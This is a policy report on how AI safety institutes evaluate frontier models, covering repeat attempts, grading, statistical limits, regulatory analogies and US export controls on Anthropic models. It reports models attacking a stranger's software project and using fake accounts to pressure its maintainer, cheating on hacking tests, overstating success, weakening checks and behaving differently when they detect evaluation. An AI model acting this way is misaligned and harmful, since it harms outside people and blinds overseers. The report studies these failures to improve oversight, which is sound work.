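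The computers the models worked on caused more trouble. There were signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle's instructions misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file that anyone could open in a normal web browser, and both models failed all ten times. An automated scan found failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode puzzles but in very few of the easy ones. Some puzzles may therefore have been hard partly because of how the testers set up their network. Another institute with a more open connection might have got higher scores from the same models.

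### One attempt or ten

Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same on 39. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows.

Imagine an erratic model that has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 tasks every time it tries. A steady model always solves the same 20 tasks and never solves the other 80. If each gets one attempt per task, both score about 20%. The erratic model's score varies by chance, with a margin of roughly eight points either way. (The standard deviation is the square root of 100 × 0.2 × 0.8, which is 4 tasks, and about 95% of results fall within twice that.)

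The results change if each model gets ten attempts at every task and a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds. The erratic model fails each attempt with a probability of 0.8. If the attempts are independent, it fails all ten with a probability of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so it solves about 89% of the tasks.

| Attempts per task | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
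| 3 | 49% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% |

Both 20% and 89% are correct descriptions of the erratic model. A company that wants an agent to answer each customer once should look at the 20%. A government worried about hackers should look at the 89%, because a hacker can often try ten times and needs to succeed only once. If two institutes haven't agreed on the number of attempts, one could report 20% and the other 89% for the same model on the same tasks. If both use a single attempt, they will give the same score to two very different models.

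Even if two institutes agree to give the erratic model one attempt per task, their scores could easily differ by 10 points by chance. If each gave it ten attempts per task and reported the average rather than the best, their scores would rarely differ by more than about 3.5 points. On the hacking puzzles, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off.

Repeating the test does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. The steady model scores 20% every time on these 100 tasks, but it might score 14% or 26% on 100 others of the same kind. NIST has published statistical methods for estimating this sort of uncertainty and tried them on results from 22 models and three tests. In many cases, the methods gave more precise estimates than current techniques.

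The number of attempts is one part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Testers can also write better instructions, supply more tools or let the model reason for longer, as the US center did in the 2024 reading test. Using the same instructions for every model makes comparisons simple, but a model that responds badly to them will look weaker than it is. If each institute instead looks for the best instructions for each model, the score depends partly on the tester's skill and patience. The UK institute, with its much larger budget, might find abilities that the US center misses even if both follow the same written method. Two institutes that want comparable results therefore have to agree on how hard to try, such as how many versions of the instructions to test and how much computing power to use. Drug regulators don't have this problem with generics, because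 the amount of drug a pill releases doesn't depend on the laboratory's skill.

### What the members have agreed

The members' first attempt at common ground was the list they published in February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed on eight points:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it.

- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.

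- They should choose settings that fit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its typical performance.

- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.

- They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.

- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.

- Evaluators should estimate uncertainty and make tests resemble real use.

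- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Competent testers would probably not object to any of these. Two institutes can follow them and still test the same model in very different ways, as long as both record what they did.

The members also listed five open questions: whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm, what testers with limited resources should do first, what information testers should share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test whole systems instead of models. Individual institutes have since published answers to three of these, but the answers are their own views and not positions of the network. France's institute, INESIA, addressed the question about limited resources, according to the AI Security Institute. It advises testers to work out which decision a result will inform, start with quick tests,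 and go deeper only if they find something.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US center at NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on tests that software can run and grade. NIST said that consistent practices in this area were only beginning to emerge. In response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented findings on the reliability of AI agents.

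The network's guidance of July 2026, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on that draft. (NAAIMES is the network's abbreviation of its own name.) It is much more specific than the February list, and many of its recommendations address problems from the joint exercises:

- **Grading.** Testers who compare models should always use the same scoring rules and graders. They should check an AI judge against human verdicts on a representative sample.

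- **Instructions.** Testers may vary the instructions and settings if the goal is to find out what a model can do. They should record every change and its effect.

- **Attempts.** They should run several trials of each task, and state whether the score reflects the best attempt, the average or the majority.

- **Hosting.** They should name the company whose computers ran the model, because the same model can perform differently with different providers. Outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero.

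- **Records.** They should keep full logs, the exact version of the test code and the settings.

NAAIMES also warns against tuning a test on the tasks that produce the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. A tester who rewrites the instructions until a model does well on 100 tasks has partly fitted the instructions to those tasks. NAAIMES suggests tuning on 70–80% of the tasks and using the rest only once, for the reported result.

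This rule of thumb is sensible for large tests but makes scores on small ones imprecise. Cybench has 40 puzzles, so a tester who followed the rule would report a score based on 8 to 12 of them. With 12 puzzles, a single lucky solution raises the score by more than eight percentage points. NAAIMES says the percentages are only a starting point, but the conflict between a clean test and a precise one remains. Longer tests would help, but they require writing more puzzles.

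Another recommendation could hide errors. NAAIMES advises testers to compare their early results with scores published by the developer or others, and to investigate large differences. This is a good way to catch a badly configured model, but testers who look for mistakes only when their results differ from published scores will miss mistakes that bring the two closer together. Preregistration, which means fixing the method in writing beforehand, would make this less likely. NAAIMES supports the practice, and the three institutes discussed it after the 2024 math test.

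### How far this is from a standard

A generic-drug study has an agreed quantity to measure, a method for measuring it, a tolerance for error and a consequence that follows from the result. Of these four, the AI network has made real progress only on the method, and mostly for the simplest tests. The July guidance does not cover tests of agents, of safeguards or of how much a model helps a human user. NAAIMES says much of its advice also applies to agents, but the largest disagreements in the joint exercises came from grading agents, and bugs and blocked connections also affected them.

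Even for simple tests, neither the February list nor the July guidance specifies how close two institutes' results should be before either can rely on the other's. This already matters in Europe because, as NAAIMES notes, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. Without an agreed tolerance, a company and the EU's AI Office could argue about whether a five-point difference meets that requirement.

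The members could probably agree on a tolerance for question-and-answer tests fairly soon. The 2024 math test suggests that institutes using the same code and settings can get scores within a point or two of one another. Agreement on agent tests will take longer, and some of the findings about agents may already be out of date. In the 2025 exercise, a larger token limit hardly helped, but NAAIMES now points to work by the UK institute in which larger limits raised success rates on hacking tasks. A standard that fixed the limit at 2.5 million tokens in 2025 might have understated what later models can do. A more durable standard would set a procedure, such as raising the limit until the score stops improving.

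Another way to get comparable results is for one body to run the test for everyone. NIST has started a program that tests models on data they have not seen, initially for models that work with images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This makes models easier to compare and cheating harder. But if only one laboratory holds the data, nobody else can discover whether it has made a mistake like Singapore's.

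Comparing results requires several members that can run the tests themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published records of all three joint exercises to see what each institute did. Singapore and the UK led and ran tests in all three, Australia ran tests in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU ran tests in one each. The records include no model runs by Canada or Kenya, although both translated prompts and reviewed responses, and Kenya wrote new tasks. The published reports may be incomplete, and Canada may have chosen its role, since it does not lack computing resources. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least part of an exercise. They want Kenya and others to be able to set their own priorities, but the change would also give the network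 more independent checks on every result.

The network could learn a lot from an exercise like the Basel Committee's. All ten members would run the same downloadable model on the same tasks, with written settings and without seeing one another's results, and then publish the full spread of results. National measurement institutes routinely compare their laboratories in this way. The exercise would require no new laws or secrets from developers, though Canada, Kenya and perhaps others might need computing power and staff. The AI network has not yet published such a comparison, and Adan and colleagues found no joint exercises at all after July 2025.

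## Does a test result tell a government what to do?

If all ten members ran such a comparison and their scores matched to within a point, officials would know that the test was reproducible, but not yet whether it was valid, meaning that the score supports the conclusion they want to draw.

Doctors can agree on a test result and still choose a treatment that kills people. In the 1980s, many doctors gave encainide or flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, because such patients are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which any hospital could confirm by counting beats on a recording. Then the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large American study, tested the drugs against a placebo. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

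### How a drug trial or a reactor study leads to a decision

Drug regulators prefer trials that measure what patients care about. In a trial of about 8,400 people with heart failure, published in 2014, 26.5% of patients on an older drug died of heart disease or went to the hospital with heart failure, compared with 21.8% of patients on a new drug, Entresto. Symptoms of low blood pressure, such as dizziness, affected 14.0% of patients on Entresto and 9.2% on the older drug. For every 100 patients, a regulator could weigh about five avoided deaths or hospital stays against about five extra cases of these symptoms. The FDA approved Entresto in July 2015, and the European Union followed in November. The decision took judgment, but the trial had measured the benefits and harms in people much like those who would later take the drug.

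Nuclear engineers can't run trials of reactor meltdowns, so they calculate how often to expect them. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in one power cut out of 2,500, or once in 50,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of many such sequences to estimate how often the reactor's core would suffer damage. The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled almost all the backup generators.

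In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Its staff use a simpler benchmark, that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. They will normally consider a change to a plant if it raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million, but not if the increase is more than one in 100,000.

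There is some reason to doubt these estimates. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have had core meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American benchmark, though the reactors varied in design and regulation. The NRC therefore also requires physical protections, such as containment buildings, whatever the calculated risk. Still, an official who receives an estimate knows what to compare it with and what action normally follows.

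### When two regulators see the same evidence

In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (2020), Kashoki and colleagues compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 drugs. The agencies agreed on whether to approve a drug in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on how one counts second attempts. They disagreed mostly because they drew different conclusions about how well a drug worked. The second most common reason was that companies had given them different clinical data.

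Some of this agreement would have happened anyway, because companies rarely submit a drug that they expect to fail. If two agencies each approved 90% of applications at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The real agencies agreed more often than that, but the margin is smaller than it appears from the headline figure.

The US and European drug regulators, the FDA and the EMA, disagreed about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the American company Biogen. Two trials with the same design gave conflicting results. In one, patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, and in the other they did no better. Brain scans in both trials showed that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in people with the disease. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug because it judged that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to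 help patients. That December the EMA's experts recommended refusing it. They considered the link between amyloid and patients' symptoms unproven, and about four in ten patients on the high dose had shown swelling or bleeding in the brain. Biogen withdrew its European application in 2022 and gave up the drug in 2024.

Both agencies accepted the scans but disagreed about whether the scans predicted anything that patients or their families would notice. AI institutes should expect this kind of dispute often, because most of their tests, like brain scans, measure something that might predict harm rather than the harm itself, as a count of deaths would.

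### What a hacking score leaves out

In spring 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks. To estimate harm from this result, an official would have to know how many people will try to attack someone with the model, how often its safeguards will stop them, how many could have succeeded without it, and how real defenses compare with the simulated ones.

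The answers could differ even if the model's score stayed the same. If 1,000 people try in a year, safeguards stop 99% of them and half of the rest succeed, there are five successful attacks. If 100,000 people try, safeguards stop only 90% and half of the rest succeed, there are 5,000. Nuclear plants have recorded for decades how often backup generators fail to start, but nobody has comparable records for criminals who use AI.

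Even the first step, from score to ability, can be unreliable. In July 2026 UK AISI said that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. A model that stumbles on the answer in a file that the testers forgot to hide hasn't shown that it can break into a network. (Then again, finding what somebody forgot to hide is a large part of hacking.)

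Scores are more useful for comparing models. If a new model completes attacks that every earlier model failed, a government has good reason to warn hospitals and power companies, even if nobody can estimate how many attacks to expect.

### Failures too rare to see

Other evaluations test whether a model will do something it shouldn't. Suppose an institute runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the institute would still get this result about 5% of the time, since 0.997 to the thousandth power is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the institute therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The most popular AI products handle far more than a million requests a day.

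Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. With 10,000 clean runs, the institute still can't rule out 300 failures in a million uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, it would need about three million clean runs. The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. An institute that repeats ten scenarios 100 times each learns a lot about those scenarios but much less about everything else people will ask.

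Drug regulators have the same problem. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes a stomach infection in infants, after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. Doctors then began reporting cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction, which the vaccine caused in roughly one infant in 10,000. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants before regulators approved their vaccine.

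An institute can ask a chatbot 60,000 short questions far more easily than a company can enroll 60,000 infants in a trial. Long agent tasks cost much more than short questions, so testers often run only dozens or hundreds. They can still catch frequent misbehavior with so few runs, as the UK institute did in the summer of 2026.

### The UK institute investigates its own test

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet, according to its *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

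Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. The rate therefore applies to conditions that ordinary customers would not have met.

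In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model had attacked. On long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the internet. Using the same summaries, they separately asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules or would harm a real person.

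With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. When the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this part of the study also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people.

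An institute that tested Mythos 5 only by asking it questions would have wrongly given it a good rating. A second institute could have repeated the questions, got the same answers and made the same mistake.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the real target was clear and other people's software was off limits. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main reason for not trying that appeared in its written reasoning.

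| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Off limits or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Off limits or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Off limits or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Off limits or harmful |
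| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Off limits or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. It might do worse where an attack is easier. A government that saw only the scores would treat the models alike.

### Models that recognize a test

The same study shows how a model's beliefs about its surroundings can distort a result in either direction. A model that thinks everything around it is simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% may be too high. A model that suspects testers are watching it, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than usual, and the result will then be too favorable.

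The possibility of a conduct test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. It came up much more often in runs of newer Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models attacked less because Anthropic had trained them to behave better or because they had become better at detecting tests.

Anthropic investigated the incident in parallel, and the two teams shared findings. Both found that Mythos 5 attacked more readily than the other models. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they explain the newer models' restraint differently. This resembles the split over aducanumab, where both sides accepted the measurement but disagreed about what it predicted.

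Evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it may be being tested, can severely limit what testers can conclude. In January 2026 the testing organization Apollo Research found no egregious misbehavior in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo drew little from the result, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* similarly accepts that evaluation awareness could have hidden a bad tendency from the UK institute's tests for sabotage of safety research.

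Testers can set aside the runs in which a model writes that it is in a test. In a post on its alignment research blog, Anthropic describes choosing its main cases this way, but says the method is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness, since a model may notice a test without writing so. Disguising tests better may help, but models are good at inferring their situation from clues. In April 2026, UK AISI described an agent in a closed test environment that identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was.

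### Banks and Volkswagen did it too

Regulators have long dealt with companies that behave differently when they are being measured. Many banks outside the United States report their leverage, the ratio of capital to total assets, as of the last day of the quarter, so a bank can look safer by shrinking for a few days. In 2015 Benjamin Munyan, writing for the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, used confidential daily records and found that foreign banks pulled an average of $170 billion out of one American short-term lending market at the end of each quarter. In 2019 the Basel Committee responded by requiring large banks to disclose leverage ratios that use daily averages for this kind of lending.

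Supervisors did not always catch banks that made their balance sheets look smaller at reporting dates. The investment bank Lehman Brothers temporarily removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008 by recording loans as sales. A court-appointed examiner exposed the practice in 2010, after the bank had collapsed.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to a few diesel cars and drove them on public roads. In May 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens had far exceeded the limit. California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection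 Agency followed up and threatened not to approve the company's next diesel models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the deception. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The European Union has since added road tests to its laboratory tests.

In both industries, investigators looked at times or places that the company had not prepared for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does something roughly similar for AI. It avoids the problem of evaluation awareness by studying 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, looking for agents that exaggerate their success or weaken the checks on their work. But a government can't do this before a model is in use, and developers hold most of the records. A sample of that size would also miss rare disasters. Even if all 8,600 transcripts were clean, the rule above would still allow for about 350 failures in a million uses.

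Testing a hacking agent in real conditions is also more dangerous than road-testing a car. The UK institute's July evaluation came close to such a test because it used a real internet connection, and a stranger's software project became a target. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. This makes strangers safer, but models could now recognize that they are in a simulation.

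Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software on purpose, so prosecutors could charge people and the company could remove the software. An AI model, however, can learn to recognize tests without anyone at the developer wanting it to, and there is no single piece of code to delete. An honest developer may therefore sell a model that behaves better in tests than in use, and punishing the developer would not fix the problem.

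### More access does not settle it

METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that access to a company helps evaluators with these problems but leaves a lot unresolved. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading developers have promised access.

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The report lists among its limitations that models may be aware they are being evaluated more often than the company believes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but had less faith in the safeguards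 and the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Even so, it matters to a government that they agreed because the model's ability was limited, since that offers no reassurance about a more capable successor.

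METR had judged an earlier Anthropic report more harshly. That report argued that the risk from AI-automated research was very low. METR had seen non-public material, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. By November METR had far deeper access. Yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it. A government with full legal powers to inspect a developer could end up just as unsure.

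### What would agreed thresholds require?

INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators to start with the decision a test should inform, according to the AI Security Institute's summary of its advice. Evaluators should also establish who will make that decision and which results would change the next step. If no result would change anything, testers with little money should probably spend it elsewhere.

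Members of the AI network face different decisions, so they could agree on a test score and reasonably do different things with it. A British official may want to know whether to warn hospitals about a new model's hacking ability. A false alarm would do little harm, so one successful simulated attack might be enough evidence. The EU's AI Office may be considering whether to take the same model off the market, which would cost the developer a lot of money and end in court. It would want repeated tests, evidence about the safeguards and an answer to the developer's objections. A Kenyan ministry that wants a chatbot for farmers may not care about hacking.

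If members wanted to act together, they would need something like the NRC's benchmark: a named harm, a way to estimate its risk, a tolerable level of that risk and a consequence for exceeding that level. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. The declaration from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, contained no such thresholds.

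Developers have written their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August report lists revised thresholds for AI-automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The revisions may well be improvements, but a drug company can't rewrite the standard its drug has to meet. It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

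The institutes may not need a single number for acceptable risk. The FDA and the EMA don't have one for drugs, yet they reach the same decision in most cases because they ask for similar trials and weigh the same kinds of benefit and harm. Institutes could begin with simple triggers announced before testing. For example, if a model completes a full simulated attack in any of ten attempts, members would warn power grid operators before the model's release. Members would have to agree only that the ability is worrying, not on how many attacks would follow. Such triggers would be somewhat arbitrary and would produce false alarms, but members could adjust them as they learned.

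Legislators would also have to decide what happens when a result is unclear. A drug company has to prove that its drug works, so an inconclusive trial counts against approval. In most of the network's member countries, doubt about whether Opus 5.5 behaves well or merely recognizes tests has no legal consequences for Anthropic. For the most dangerous abilities, legislators could put the burden of proof on developers, who would then have a strong reason to pay for better tests.

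## What happens when the tested technology is a national-security asset?

Agreed triggers are useless to an institute that can't access the model. The UK institute had always depended on developers for access, and in 2026 it turned out to depend on the US government as well.

### Two models that foreigners could not use

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The UK institute also tested the preview, which became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). On 9 June Anthropic released two successors with similar technical foundations (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models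 over security risks*). Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, went to the public.

Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. The company would need a license to export either model or to give any foreigner in the United States access to it, and would face penalties for doing so without one, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

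Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. But export law already lets the Commerce Department require licenses for technology that matters to national security. The US government can therefore stop a model quickly, but with a power that Congress designed to keep technology away from foreigners, not to check whether a product is safe.

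Several reasons for the controls appeared in press reports. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got around its safeguards, and that the government had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. In his letter, Lutnick raised the fear that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). A source told Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos 5, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had received only spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known.

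All of these concerns could have played a part. But a foreign government that wanted the controls lifted couldn't tell which problem Anthropic had to solve first.

Allies lost access along with everyone else. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The British government spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. In Singapore, another member of the AI network, an opposition politician asked how the government would secure access if the US imposed further restrictions, according to the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026).

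The controls did not last long. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American partners, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House called the policy volatile and warned that cutting off foreign institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

OpenAI also limited the release of its next models in June after the government asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government did not need a license requirement to get this result. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement.

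### Did the UK institute lose access in June?

The institute probably lost access to the models, but nobody has confirmed this publicly. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organizations that had access to both models before their release. Anthropic also listed the institute among those that had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. Both statements are about the weeks before the order. The minister accepted that the models were now unavailable worldwide, and did not say that the institute was an exception.

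The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, which on its face includes the institute's British staff. Chatham House describes the restrictions as applying to AI safety institutes outside the United States but does not name the British one. The Commerce Department could have granted the institute a license without telling the public. The British government might not have announced the license either, because it does not give a running commentary on which models the institute tests, as a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says.

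If the institute did lose access, the loss lasted at most about two and a half weeks and came after it had tested both models. The more serious problem is that the order, as Anthropic described it, treated a foreign government's testers like any other foreign user, so Britain had to lobby the White House. American drug law, by contrast, has a separate category for foreign regulators that can keep secrets.

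By July the institute was testing Mythos 5 again. This was the exercise in which the model attacked a stranger's software project.

### A request instead of a license

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given it to the UK institute beforehand, although comparable American organizations had received it. According to The Next Web, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

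The institute had caught Mythos 5 misbehaving in a July test, a few weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave no reason for the decision and did not link it to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An administration official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

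The idea behind the policy is sensible, because whoever first gets a model that is good at finding software flaws has a head start, and a government will want to fix its own systems before anyone else can look for the flaws. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so delaying the institute's access could leave them less time to prepare. A British government spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Either American officials had already finished with that model, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

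On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Reuters repeated the report but could not immediately get comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The institute's October study of the July incident included runs with Mythos 5.1, so the institute had evidently gained some access to that model by then.

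Butcher describes the September intervention as an order, while Reuters and Politico describe it as a request. The legal difference is large because a company may refuse a request, but in practice Anthropic had seen in June what could happen after it refused one.

Lutnick's Commerce Department made the June decision under export law, and a White House office made the September decision without citing any public rule. None of the October reports names the official who reversed the September decision. The UK institute's next test may therefore depend on relations between the British and American governments at the time. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls the institute's position a system of patronage, dependent on the goodwill of American companies and now, officials suspect, of the American government too.

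Some observers expect worse. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argued that a network of institutes led from London could look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, The Next Web reported. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a worrying precedent and noted that the British institute has more capacity than the American one. That gap is a good argument for letting Britain in, because Washington spends so little on its own testing center that it loses a lot by turning away free help from a much better-funded one.

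### A benchmark that allies cannot read

The preference for American officials to go first is also part of Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models get the "covered" label using a classified benchmark that mainly measures hacking ability. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the order's most important novelty as a government getting access before anyone else, on criteria that no outsider can see.

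Officials have good reasons for some secrecy. A realistic hacking test may use software flaws that only the NSA knows about, and publishing the test would help attackers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

Because of this secrecy, an ally can't rerun the test or judge whether the threshold is sensible. Even a foreign official who learned that a new model lacked the label wouldn't know whether it fell just short, scored very low or, since developers take part voluntarily, never took the test. If a company delays a release by a month or limits it to a few American partners, the official might guess that the model did well, but companies also delay models for commercial reasons.

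The EU publishes its equivalent of the NSA's threshold. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. This measures the computation that went into a model rather than the danger it poses, and it will probably become less useful over time. But anyone can read it or argue about it in court, and other countries can copy it into their laws. They can't adopt the NSA's unpublished threshold, even though it may be a much better measure of danger.

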